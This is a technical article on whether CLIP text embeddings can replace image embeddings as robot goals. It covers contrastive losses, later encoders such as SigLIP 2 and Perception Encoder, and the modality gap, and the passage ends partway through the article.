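# CLIP and robot goals: can a text embedding stand in for an image embedding?

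## Robot goals, CLIP, and the claim that images and text are interchangeable

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together so that a picture and its caption would get similar vectors.

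Robotics researchers saw a use for this because it is easy to train a robot on goals given as pictures, but most people would rather tell a robot what they want than show it. Suppose a robot has learned to bring about whatever a photograph shows. If CLIP's vector for the sentence "put the red block in the drawer" is close enough to its vector for a photograph of a red block in a drawer, the robot might carry out the sentence with no training on language. Whether this works has to be tested, but the answer depends largely on how close the two vectors need to be.

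### How CLIP compares a picture with a sentence

An encoder is a network that turns an image or a text into a vector, called an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each encoder ends in a projection into a shared embedding space, which makes it possible to compare an image with a text.

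CLIP compares embeddings by the angle between them. It scales every embedding to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings (the sum of the products of their matching entries) equals the cosine of that angle (*Generative Models*, 2026). This cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Training raises it between a picture and its own caption and lowers it between a picture and the captions of other pictures.

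Captions therefore determine which images count as similar. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) concludes that images with similar descriptions should get similar features, and images with unrelated descriptions should get different ones. By this standard, two photographs of a red block in a drawer should get similar features even if the block is five centimetres further left in one of them. Hardly any caption would record that difference, though it can make a gripper miss the block.

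CLIP's best-known result is in classification. To label a photograph, Radford and colleagues embedded the names of all the candidate classes and picked the name with the highest cosine similarity to the photograph. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 classifier without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train that model. This result explains much of the hope for CLIP in robotics, but classification only requires the right name to score higher than the wrong ones.

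### Policies, and where their goals come from

A policy is the function that chooses an agent's next action from what the agent observes. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a description of the wanted outcome as input. It is written π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given the observation s and the goal g. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes descriptions of goals, which specify the state the world should be in, from descriptions of actions, which specify the steps. "Put the red block in the drawer" is phrased as an action but can serve as a goal, because any series of movements that leaves the block in the drawer achieves it.

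Two common ways to train such a policy are reinforcement learning and behavioural cloning. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Behavioural cloning needs no reward. It uses recordings of somebody doing the task, typically a person steering the robot by remote control, and adjusts the policy to give high probability to the recorded actions.

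Either way, the training data must come with goals, and a technique called hindsight relabelling supplies them with little extra work. Suppose a robot tries to put a block in a drawer but drops it next to a mug. The recording is a failed attempt at the original goal, but a learner can use it as a successful example of "block next to the mug". *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced this technique for reinforcement learning and tested it on a toy problem in which each action flips one bit in a row of n bits, with a penalty at every step until the row matches a target exactly. A standard algorithm solved the problem only up to 13 bits, because on longer rows it almost never hit the target and so had nothing to learn from. With relabelling, the same algorithm easily solved it up to 50 bits.

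Relabelling assumes there is a function that takes any state and returns the goal that state achieves, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) states explicitly. When goals are pictures, this function is trivial because the last frame of a recording is a picture of the goal the recording reached. Any hour of robot video therefore yields thousands of examples with no human labelling.

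Any state a robot visits can serve as an image goal, but somebody has to write a sentence describing it. Lynch and Sermanet (2020) made this point in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, about a simulated robot at a table with a drawer, a door, a block and some buttons. They showed short clips to untrained annotators and asked what instruction would get the robot from the first frame to the last. Because this costs money, they collected sentences for less than 1% of their data and trained on image goals for the rest. Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, worked with a real robot arm and had a similar imbalance, with instructions for 7,000 recordings and none for another 47,000.

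But once the robot is in use, text goals are easier to give than image goals. An image goal requires a photograph of the finished state. If the user wants a block put in a drawer, the obvious way to get that photograph is to put the block there, take the picture and return the block to the table. The photograph also specifies details the user didn't ask for, such as the position of a mug and the light from the window. Myers and colleagues call visual goals less practical for real applications, and Lynch and Sermanet find them often impractical outside simulation. A sentence takes two seconds and can leave out the irrelevant details. This makes it appealing to train on images and give commands in text.

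### Four uses of CLIP in an agent

Success with CLIP in robotics is not by itself evidence for this plan, because researchers have used CLIP in at least four ways and only some of them involve goals.

An agent can use CLIP for perception alone. In *Simple but Effective*, Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues (2021) built such agents, called EmbCLIP, by taking existing navigation agents and replacing the network that processes camera images with CLIP's frozen image encoder. In RoboTHOR, a simulated home where the agent must find an object of a given category, EmbCLIP succeeded in 47% of test episodes. The same agent with an encoder trained on ImageNet labels succeeded in 34%, and the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard in 28%.

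The goal in that experiment was a whole number from 0 to 11, one for each object category. Each number indexed a row of 32 values in a table that the agent learned from scratch, so no CLIP text embedding was involved. The camera images never reached the shared space either, because the researchers removed the last layers of the image encoder and used the features underneath. There was also a smaller gain in a task where the goal is a pair of coordinates (97% against 94%). These results are good evidence that CLIP's image features help a robot see, but the experiments didn't test whether a text embedding can stand in for an image embedding.

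One side experiment in the same paper comes closer. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a small agent using CLIP text embeddings of object names as goals for eight of the twelve categories, then tested it on the other four. It succeeded in 17% of episodes with familiar objects and 8% with new ones, compared with about 2% for random actions. Among the new objects, it did best with apples (about 15%) and barely beat chance with house plants. These results are weak, but they suggest some transfer from familiar words to new ones. However, the agent had text goals in both training and testing, so the experiment did not test whether a text embedding can replace an image embedding.

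A second use of CLIP is as a detector that matches words to places. *CoWs on PASTURE* (Gadre, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) describes a version called CLIP on Wheels, which involves no navigation training. The robot builds a map from a depth camera and explores by driving to the nearest edge of the known area. Meanwhile, CLIP scores how well parts of each camera image, for instance nine patches, match the name of the wanted object, and the scores are added to the map. Once a score passes a threshold, an ordinary path planner drives the robot to that spot.

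This beat the text-goal version of EmbCLIP, which had trained for 60 million steps, by 15.6 percentage points on objects new to that agent. Even so, CLIP with nine patches found the object in only 20% of RoboTHOR episodes at most. OWL-ViT, a detector fine-tuned from a CLIP-like model, reached about 27%, and an agent with supervised training on the task reached 66%. *Reliable Semantic Understanding for Real World Zero-shot Object Goal Navigation* (2024) later reported 35% for a system that also works without task training. When Gadre and colleagues used CLIP to compare the whole image with phrases such as "a plant in the top left of the image", success stayed below 3%.

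The CLIP on Wheels benchmark, PASTURE, includes goals similar to "the red block in the drawer". With OWL-ViT as the detector, the robot found objects described by colour, size or material in 26% of episodes, or 19% when the room also held a different-looking object of the same kind, such as a green apple beside the red one. For objects described by position, the corresponding rates were 19% and 16%. So words like "red" and "in the drawer" helped less than one would like. Still, CLIP on Wheels doesn't require much of the shared embedding space. The text only has to score higher against the right image patch than against the others, and the planner then receives a point on a map, so no learned policy takes an embedding as its goal.

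In the third use, a text embedding does stand in for an image embedding. The designer encodes goal pictures with CLIP's image encoder, trains a policy on those vectors, and at test time gives the same policy a vector from the text encoder. The fourth use treats CLIP as a reward function. CLIP scores each camera image against the goal sentence, and reinforcement learning tries to increase that score, which is the cosine similarity between their embeddings. Both uses rely on CLIP's shared embedding space to specify goals, but the fourth compares text and image vectors rather than substituting one for the other.

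### The interchangeability claim as an argument

The third use is based on the idea that a text goal's embedding can replace an image goal's embedding as input to the same policy. *ZSON* (Majumdar, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022) explicitly states the hypothesis that images and language "can be used interchangeably" to create goals. The reasoning needs four premises.

1. A picture and a text that match get similar vectors.
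2. The two vectors are similar in absolute position, closely enough for one to replace the other.
3. The vector keeps every fact that separates the wanted outcome from the alternatives.
4. A policy trained on image vectors acts on those facts when it receives text vectors too.

A text goal will therefore steer the policy much as the matching image goal would. Let f be the image encoder and h the text encoder. The policy π(a | s, f(g)) trains on goal images g, and the conclusion is that π(a | s, h(ℓ)) behaves much the same when the sentence ℓ describes g.

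The first premise, that CLIP matches images with their captions, is roughly what its training aims at, and the classification results support it. The second, that a text embedding can stand in for an image embedding, is much stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that the photograph of the block in the drawer has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "a red block in a drawer" and 0.20 with "a red block on a table". CLIP then picks the right caption. Yet a cosine of 0.30 is an angle of about 73 degrees, nearer to a right angle than to a match, and two photographs of the same drawer might lie far closer to each other than either does to its caption. Measurements of real embeddings show this kind of separation between images and text, which is called the modality gap. CLIP can still rank captions correctly despite the gap, but a policy that has only ever received image embeddings may not work when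 given text embeddings.

The third premise is that the goal vector contains enough detail to identify the goal. To put the red block in the drawer, the policy must be able to tell from the vector that the object is the block rather than the mug, that the block is red rather than blue, and that it ends up in the drawer rather than on top of the cabinet. If photographs of "in" and "on top of" get nearly the same vector, the policy cannot tell the two goals apart, and this problem affects image goals as much as text goals. Some information is missing even before encoding, since a photograph of a closed drawer does not show whether there is a block inside.

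Even if all the needed facts are there, the policy may use others. A goal photograph also shows the mug, which the sentence doesn't mention, and if the mug's position happens to help predict the recorded actions, training will make the policy depend on it. Myers and colleagues warn that in their own system, a policy trained jointly with its goal encoders can come to rely on visual features that language goals lack. Their training included some language data to counteract this, but a policy trained on pictures alone has none. That makes the fourth premise the hardest to establish by looking at CLIP, since it is a claim about the policy and only a test of the policy can settle it.

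If CLIP's image and text vectors are not close, the argument for substituting one for the other fails, but the substitution may still work. For example, if the vectors differ by a fixed offset, a policy that is insensitive to that offset will work with either. A robot's success with a text goal therefore does not show that the two vectors are close.

Using similarity as a reward requires a different premise, that states with higher scores are nearer the goal. This must also hold for the states a robot reaches as it learns to increase its reward. The second premise above is not needed, because the sentence stays fixed and only the camera images change. Even if every image scores low against every text, the reward can still rise as the block approaches the drawer.

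A reward that grows with closeness to the goal can be a poor guide even when the designer measures closeness exactly. In simulated pushing, sliding and lifting tasks, Andrychowicz and colleagues got better results from a plain signal of success or failure than from graded rewards like this. A CLIP score is a graded reward with errors in it, and reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest. If the robot holds the red block up to the camera in front of the open drawer, the picture contains both a red block and a drawer, so it may well score higher than a view of the block lying half-hidden inside. That would be a false positive reward, a high reward for a state in which the goal has not been reached. An occasional error like this would do little harm in a photo search, but a robot that finds one while learning will keep returning to it.

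## How contrastive training brings images and their captions together

The first premise of the interchangeability claim is that a matching picture and text get similar vectors. CLIP's training supports this only as a claim about ranking because of its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

### One training step

Radford and colleagues give the core of a CLIP training step in nine lines of pseudocode. Each step takes a batch of N image-text pairs (N = 32,768 for CLIP). The two encoders embed the images and captions, and the program scales every embedding to length 1.

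Next, the program takes the dot product of every image embedding with every text embedding. This gives an N by N table of cosine similarities, which has more than a billion entries at CLIP's batch size. The entry in row i and column j is the similarity between image i and caption j, so the matched pairs lie on the diagonal.

The program then divides every entry by a number called the temperature, written τ, and applies a softmax to each row. A softmax raises e to the power of each entry and divides by the row's total, so the row becomes a set of probabilities that add up to 1. One can read them as the model's guesses about which caption belongs to picture i. The cross-entropy loss for the row is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct caption. It is 0 if that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. The same calculation down each column covers the reverse problem,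 finding the picture that belongs to a given caption. If cᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, the loss for the whole batch is:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(cᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(cᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

This is the symmetric form of a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. After computing L for a batch, the program changes both encoders slightly to lower it, then moves on to a new batch. Radford and colleagues went through their 400 million pairs 32 times, in about 390,000 steps.

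### Why a small margin is enough

Suppose, for illustration, that every matched pair in a batch has a cosine similarity of 0.30 and every mismatched pair 0.20. All rows and columns then contribute equally, and the formula reduces to

L = log( 1 + (N − 1) · exp(−m/τ) )

where m is the margin between matched and mismatched pairs, here 0.10. CLIP learns its temperature during training. Radford and colleagues did not let it fall below 0.01, which means the program never multiplies similarities by more than 100, because training became unstable otherwise. According to Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, the temperature started at 0.07 and ended up at that limit.

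| Batch size | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs | Temperature | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 32,768 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 32,768 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 32,768 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 32,768 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 8.97 |

With three pairs, the loss is almost zero. In a full-sized batch, the same margin gives a loss of 0.91, because the 32,767 wrong captions each get a little of the probability, leaving only 40% for the right one. The right caption still ranks first in its row. Widening the margin to 0.15 raises its share to 99% and cuts the loss to about 0.01. Random guessing would give a loss of 10.4.

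The row with 0.90 and 0.80 has the same loss as the one with 0.30 and 0.20. Adding a constant to every similarity in the table never changes the loss, because the constant cancels in the softmax. So InfoNCE depends on how much more similar matched pairs are than mismatched ones, and has no separate term for how similar a matched pair is. Once matched pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.35 (an angle of about 70 degrees) and the rest are at 0.20, moving every picture to the same point as its caption would lower the loss by at most 0.01, because the loss cannot go below zero.

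The margin needed for a low loss depends heavily on the temperature. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, a margin of 0.10 is hardly better than guessing. Reducing the loss to 0.01 at that temperature would take a margin of about 1.05. Matched pairs would have to coincide and mismatched pairs would have to be slightly more than 90 degrees apart, which is a little more than so many vectors can achieve. At a temperature of 0.01, a margin of 0.15 gives the same loss. Lowering the temperature during training therefore allows the model to reach a low loss while matched pairs are still far apart.

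In real batches, mismatched pairs vary in similarity, and the wrong captions most similar to the picture count far more than the others. At a temperature of 0.01, a wrong caption whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times as much weight in the softmax. But the loss still depends only on differences between similarities.

### SigLIP's sigmoid loss

The main alternative to InfoNCE comes from Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*. Their model, SigLIP, treats every cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no problem, namely whether this picture and this caption belong together:

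L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t · cᵢⱼ + b) )

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into a probability, and zᵢⱼ is 1 for matched pairs and −1 for all others. The learned number t replaces 1/τ, and b is a learned offset. *BiCLIP* (2026) writes SigLIP's score the same way and adds that classification with SigLIP usually still applies a softmax to the candidate classes' scores.

Almost every cell is a mismatch, so without the offset, training would start with large corrections to account for how rare matches are. Zhai and colleagues start with t = 10 and b = −10, which gives a pair with a cosine near zero an initial match probability of about 0.00005. In a batch of 32,768, each row has one match, so the true rate is about 0.00003.

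The sigmoid loss has a separate term for each cell, so the program can work through the table in pieces, whereas InfoNCE needs the total of a whole row before it can score any cell in it. Using four of Google's TPU-v4 chips, Zhai and colleagues could fit batches of 4,096 pairs with the sigmoid loss and 2,048 with InfoNCE. The sigmoid loss also produced clearly better models in batches below about 16,000 pairs. In larger batches the two losses gave similar results, and the gains from increasing batch size had mostly levelled off by about 32,000 pairs for both.

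This loss pushes each matched pair's score above zero, but it doesn't require the pair to be close in absolute terms. Training also learns b, which shifts the cosine at which a pair scores zero. If every cosine rises by 0.1, lowering b by 0.1t leaves the loss unchanged. *BiCLIP* notes that SigLIP embeddings have a modality gap, as CLIP's do.

### Alignment and uniformity

There is a theoretical argument that contrastive training should do better than this and bring matched pairs together completely. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, analysed a simpler setting with one encoder f, in which a matched pair (x, y) is typically two random crops of the same picture. They proved that as the number M of mismatched competitors grows, the loss minus log M approaches

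−(1/τ) E[ f(x) · f(y) ] + E[ log E[ exp( f(x) · f(x⁻)/τ ) ] ]

where E is an average over the data and x⁻ is a random competitor. The term on the left measures alignment and is lowest when matched pairs have identical embeddings. The term on the right measures uniformity and is lowest when the embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere of unit vectors, if the encoder can achieve that. Uniformity prevents the trivial solution of giving every picture the same vector, which would be perfectly aligned and useless.

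Wang and Isola also defined a measure of each property that can be computed on a finite set of embeddings. Alignment is the average, over matched pairs, of the distance between the two embeddings raised to a chosen power. Uniformity is the logarithm of the average of exp(−t‖u − v‖²) over random pairs u and v, where t is a positive constant. Both measures tracked how well encoders did on later tasks, and encoders trained directly on the two did about as well as contrastively trained ones or better. Alignment and uniformity therefore describe contrastive training more usefully than the common account that it maximises the information two views share. Wang and Isola point out that optimising a tighter bound on that information can produce worse encoders.

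The result carries over to CLIP's two encoders in an idealised form. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) proves that if the encoders can produce any arrangement of vectors and the batch size is unlimited, the InfoNCE loss is lowest when every image's vector coincides with its caption's and the pairs are spread evenly over the sphere.

The worked example differs from the theorem mainly in the number of competitors. If unlimited competitors cover the sphere, some lie arbitrarily close to any picture, so moving a picture nearer to its own caption always helps. With 32,767 competitors and a temperature of 0.01, increasing the margin beyond 0.15 adds almost no further gain. Real encoders also cannot produce every arrangement. Mager and colleagues suspect that having two separate encoders is itself a problem, because the uniformity term can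 then push images and texts into two separate groups.

### How much likelier than chance

There is an exact description of the similarity that an ideal model would give to each pair. Take one picture and N captions, of which one came with the picture and the others are random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption j is the right one is proportional to P(caption j | picture) / P(caption j). This ratio is how much more often the caption occurs with this picture than it does in general. Cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal the true ones, so the ideal similarity is

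c(picture, caption) = τ · log[ P(picture, caption) / ( P(picture) · P(caption) ) ] + constant

The rows alone would allow a different constant for each picture, and the columns alone a different one for each caption. Satisfying both requires the same constant for all pairs. An ideal score therefore estimates how much likelier the pair is than if pictures and captions were matched at random. At a temperature of 0.01, a margin of 0.10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and 0.15 to about 3.3 million. Because the constant can take any value, 0.90 against 0.80 was as good as 0.30 against 0.20.

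Trained encoders only approximate this, because a fixed-length vector cannot hold every such ratio. The formula is still helpful for robot goals. It gives a high score to words that people tend to write about similar pictures, which are not quite the same as words that are true of the picture.

### Why captions decide what the vector contains

The ideal score depends on a picture only through the captions people would give it. If the two photographs from the earlier example, which differ only in where the red block lies in the drawer, are in one batch with the same caption, the total loss in that caption's columns is lowest when both photographs score equally. Favouring one photograph raises the loss in the other's column by more than it lowers the loss in its own. Training therefore doesn't reward the encoder for recording the block's exact position, and slightly penalises it if the position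 affects the score. The vector may still contain some trace of the position, but nothing in the comparison with text makes that likely.

CLIP may also fail to learn a detail that captions do mention. Suppose a photograph's caption is "a red block in a drawer", and the other captions in the batch are about unrelated things such as weddings and cars. The words "block" and "drawer" are enough to identify the right caption, so an encoder that ignored colour would do just as well. Colour only matters if the batch also contains something like "a blue block in a drawer". In the example with a margin of 0.15, adding one wrong caption that scores the same as the right one raises the photograph's loss from 0.01 to 0.70. If such a caption appears in one batch in a thousand, ignoring colour raises the average loss by only about 0.0007. Colours are common enough in captions that CLIP can learn them from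 many other examples, but a robot's goals often depend on rarer distinctions, such as whether a lid is resting on a jar or screwed on.

This results partly from a choice made for efficiency. Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict captions word by word, which penalises the network for every word it fails to predict. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted the caption's words without their order. Replacing the simpler model's word prediction with the matching task made learning another four times faster, partly because matching is easier, since the model needs only enough of the caption's content to pick it out from the batch.

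Matching also introduces errors because the loss counts every caption from another pair as wrong, an assumption Zhai and colleagues call noisy and imperfect. If two photographs in one batch each show a red block in a drawer, training pushes each photograph away from the other's caption, even though that caption describes it correctly.

*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence that captions shape the vector. The team took a contrastively trained image encoder and trained it further on 17 million videos, varying only the accompanying text. They then measured how often the encoder ranked the right photograph first for a caption in COCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions. It scored 49.4% before the extra training and 47.3% after training with the videos' own titles and descriptions. When a language model rewrote that text using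 a generated description of what the video shows, the score rose to 56.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, which tests whether the encoder can name the main object in a picture, stayed between 83.2% and 83.5% throughout. More descriptive captions thus mainly improved the encoder's ability to find a picture from a sentence, which is the ability a robot needs if it takes sentences as goals.

### CLIP's first results

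OpenAI collected CLIP's training pairs by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly words and phrases from Wikipedia, and included at most 20,000 pairs per query. The versions of CLIP that used a Vision Transformer did best, and the largest of them trained for 12 days on 256 graphics processors.

CLIP matched ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 76.2% accuracy, and the right class was among its top five predictions 95% of the time. Visual N-Grams, an earlier system that worked from text in a similar way, had reached 11.5%. Radford and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison of methods, because CLIP was trained with ten times as much data and probably over a thousand times as much computation.

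CLIP's ImageNet accuracy depended on the wording of the text prompts. Replacing a bare class name with "A photo of a" followed by the name added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text embeddings of 80 such templates added another 3.5. Radford and colleagues attribute the first gain to the training data, in which images are usually paired with descriptive sentences and rarely with single words. Robot instructions have a similar problem, because commands such as "Put the red block in the drawer" rarely appear as captions for photographs of the finished result.

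Class names are short, so tests with full sentences are better evidence about the first premise. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for the original CLIP (ViT-L/14). Given a COCO caption, the model ranked the right photograph first 36.5% of the time, and given a photograph, it ranked a correct caption first 56.3% of the time. On Flickr30k, a similar collection, the figures were 65.2% and 85.2%. Picking one item from a large collection is hard, and some of the errors will be near-misses where another picture fits the caption almost as well. These results still support the premise as a claim about ranking. Matched pairs tend to be more similar than mismatched ones, with frequent exceptions when the alternatives are close.

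Radford and colleagues also found CLIP quite weak at counting objects in synthetic scenes and at judging the distance to the nearest car. Captions seldom give distances, so the weakness at judging distance is roughly what one would expect from training on them.

### The encoders of 2025 and 2026

Later encoders kept the basic method but changed the data and the additional training. SigLIP 2 is Google DeepMind's successor to SigLIP, and Perception Encoder is from Meta. The table compares the largest models with the original CLIP. The COCO columns show how often the right item ranked first.

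| Encoder | Training pairs | Loss that compares images with text | ImageNet, zero-shot | COCO, caption to photograph | COCO, photograph to caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 400 million | InfoNCE | 75.5% | 36.5% | 56.3% |
| SigLIP 2 (g/16) | from 10 billion images | sigmoid | 85.0% | 56.1% | 72.8% |
| Perception Encoder (G) | 5.4 billion, plus 22 million videos | InfoNCE | 85.4% | 58.1% | 75.4% |

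SigLIP 2 adds several tasks to the sigmoid loss. From the start of training, a text decoder attached to the image encoder has to write captions, locate described regions and describe regions from their coordinates. Having to produce the words and positions makes up for some of what matching leaves out. In the last fifth of training, the encoder also learns to predict the features of a whole image from a small part of it, and to fill in the features of hidden patches. Tschannen and colleagues report better localisation as a result. But the decoder reads the encoder's separate features for each image patch, before the encoder pools them into one vector, so the sigmoid loss is still the only part of training that compares an image vector with a text vector. The data cover 109 languages, with 90% of the pairs from English web pages.

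Bolya and colleagues stayed closer to CLIP. They kept its contrastive loss and added a smaller one, applied to a sixteenth of the batch, which trains the encoder to produce the same features for an image with hidden patches as for the full image. They also used batches of 131,000 pairs, although Zhai and colleagues had found little benefit beyond 32,000. In a smaller experiment, ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.6 points when Bolya and colleagues doubled the batch from 32,000 to 64,000, but they also doubled the number of pairs seen, so it is unclear how much the batch size contributed. They flipped training images left to right without changing the captions, which could hurt a robot's performance because it teaches the encoder the wrong association when a caption mentions left or right.

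Bolya and colleagues' most relevant finding for goals is that the intermediate layers of Perception Encoder rivalled specialised models at spatial tasks such as tracking and depth estimation. The output features did so only after further training. This fits the argument about captions. The network computes where things are while producing an embedding that matches text, but much of that information is harder to use in the embedding itself. EmbCLIP's good navigation results may therefore not carry over to the final embedding, since that agent took its features from below the last layers.

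In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on pairs from the worldwide web, not just English ones. According to the project's web page, Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025), there had been no established way to select and balance pairs in other languages, and earlier multilingual models tended to do worse than English-only ones. The new model scored 0.8 points higher on ImageNet than its English-only counterpart. It also ranked the right caption first for 64.3% of photographs in XM3600, a retrieval test in 36 languages. Chuang and colleagues chose the data by balancing the concepts, so that a few common ones would not dominate, and avoided using another trained model as a filter. For a robot in a workshop or laboratory, this balancing may matter more than the languages, since its tools are likely to be among the rare concepts.

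By 2026, much of the interest in these encoders comes from their use in multimodal language models, which read images as well as text. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such models from 70 vision encoders and three language models in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. In these models, a small trained network passes the encoder's output to the language model, and CLIP's text encoder isn't used. An encoder can therefore do well even if its image and text vectors lie far apart, so a high ranking is not evidence that a text embedding can stand in for an image embedding.

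Yang and colleagues also found a problem with cosine similarity. They tried to predict how useful an encoder would be by checking whether pictures that are neighbours in its space have captions that are neighbours in the language model's space. With raw cosines, the predictions had an average correlation of only 0.19 with actual performance. The correlation rose to 0.78 after they rescaled the vectors so that a few high-variance directions no longer dominated. Raw embeddings can apparently be close or distant for reasons that have little to do with what the pictures show.

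## Why image vectors and text vectors still lie apart

Whether a vector came from an image or a text affects raw cosines regardless of content. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP places images and texts in two completely separate regions of its shared embedding space. They called this separation the modality gap, where a modality is a kind of data, such as images or text. They also found it in contrastive models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences. The gap is directly relevant to the second premise of the interchangeability claim, that a matching picture and text are close enough for one vector to replace the other.

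### Measuring the gap

The most common measure is the distance between two centroids. A centroid is the average of a set of vectors, so for n images with embeddings xᵢ and captions with embeddings yᵢ,

gap = ‖ (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ ‖

Liang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.82 between CLIP's image and text vectors, using 5,000 images and captions from COCO. Two unit vectors can be at most 2 apart.

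Another measure is how accurately a linear classifier can tell image embeddings from text embeddings. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, train one on 80% of the embeddings and test it on the rest. An accuracy of 50% means the two kinds are thoroughly mixed, and 100% means a flat boundary separates them completely.

The centroids of the image and text vectors can be close together even when a classifier can tell the two kinds of vector apart. In one experiment by Fahim and colleagues, the centroids were only 0.06 apart, but the classifier was right every time. A small offset is enough to separate the modalities if every vector has it.

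The second premise is about how far a picture is from its own caption, which neither measure shows. In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) report that matched pairs from COCO had an average cosine similarity of 0.33, an angle of about 70 degrees, in a model they trained with CLIP's loss. The similarity varied little from pair to pair.

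### A toy case with perfect retrieval

A model can match every picture to its caption and still keep their vectors far apart. Suppose, for example, that each vector has two parts. One is a single modality coordinate, +0.6 for every image and −0.6 for every text. The other is a content part of length 0.8, which is the same for a picture and its caption and at right angles to the content part of every other goal. Each vector has length 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

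| Pair | From the modality coordinate | From the content part | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An image and its own caption | −0.36 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 1.20 |
| An image and the caption of another goal | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 | 1.65 |
| Images of two different goals | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.13 |

The right caption's similarity to the image is always 0.64 higher than that of the wrong ones, so caption retrieval is perfect. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the InfoNCE loss is practically zero, so further training would change almost nothing. But a photograph of the red block in the drawer is still closer to a photograph of a mug on a shelf (similarity 0.36) than to the sentence "a red block in a drawer" (0.28). Perfect retrieval therefore does not prove that text and image embeddings are interchangeable.

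The gap in the toy case is easy to close by deleting the modality coordinate and scaling the vectors back to length 1, which gives every picture the same vector as its caption.

### Real embeddings look similar

Liang and colleagues compared all pairs among 5,000 CLIP embeddings and found an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two texts, regardless of content. Grassucci and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.33 between pictures and their own captions, although in a different model. If two images have an average cosine of 0.47, the centroid of all the images has an average cosine of about 0.69 with them. So a fixed vector that contains no information about the goal can be closer to a goal photograph's embedding than the embedding of an accurate description is.

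Searches over mixed collections show the same separation. Grassucci and colleagues put the COCO images and captions into one database and retrieved the nearest neighbours of a query. These were related to the query in meaning, but always of the same modality. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) measured how well such a search finds the matching item of the other modality, using CLIP and SigLIP encoders. The score, NDCG@10, is 1 if the matching items head the list and 0 if none are among the first ten. It averaged 0.0002 over 48 settings.

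Taken literally, the second premise is therefore false for these encoders. A picture's vector is closer to other pictures' vectors than to its own caption's vector, and this is the comparison that matters for substitution.

### The gap before training

Liang and colleagues traced part of the gap to the networks' random initial weights. An untrained encoder maps all its inputs to vectors within a narrow cone. The embeddings of two images from an untrained ResNet have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and the effect persists when the inputs are pure noise. Each new set of random weights produces a cone in a different direction, so the vectors from two separate encoders are already apart before training.

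The cones come mainly from the non-linear functions between a network's layers. Networks without these functions showed little of the effect. Liang and colleagues proved that a layer with random weights followed by ReLU, a common non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, usually increases the cosine between two inputs.

This explains how the encoders begin apart, but a gap can also form when they begin together. Fahim and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, shifted its outputs to overlap with the first encoder's, and used identical images as the matched pairs. They trained on 2,048 images until the loss reached zero. The classifier's accuracy at telling the two encoders' outputs apart rose from 50% to 100%. This shows that training can separate the encoders, but it doesn't account for the size of CLIP's gap, because the final distance between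 centroids was only 0.06, compared with 0.82 in CLIP.

Mager and colleagues got a much larger gap after giving two image encoders identical initial weights and training them on pairs of altered views of handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the centroids of the two encoders' outputs ended up 0.75 apart, and a classifier could separate the outputs perfectly. A gap can therefore form without different starting positions, though these may still contribute to CLIP's.

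### Low temperature

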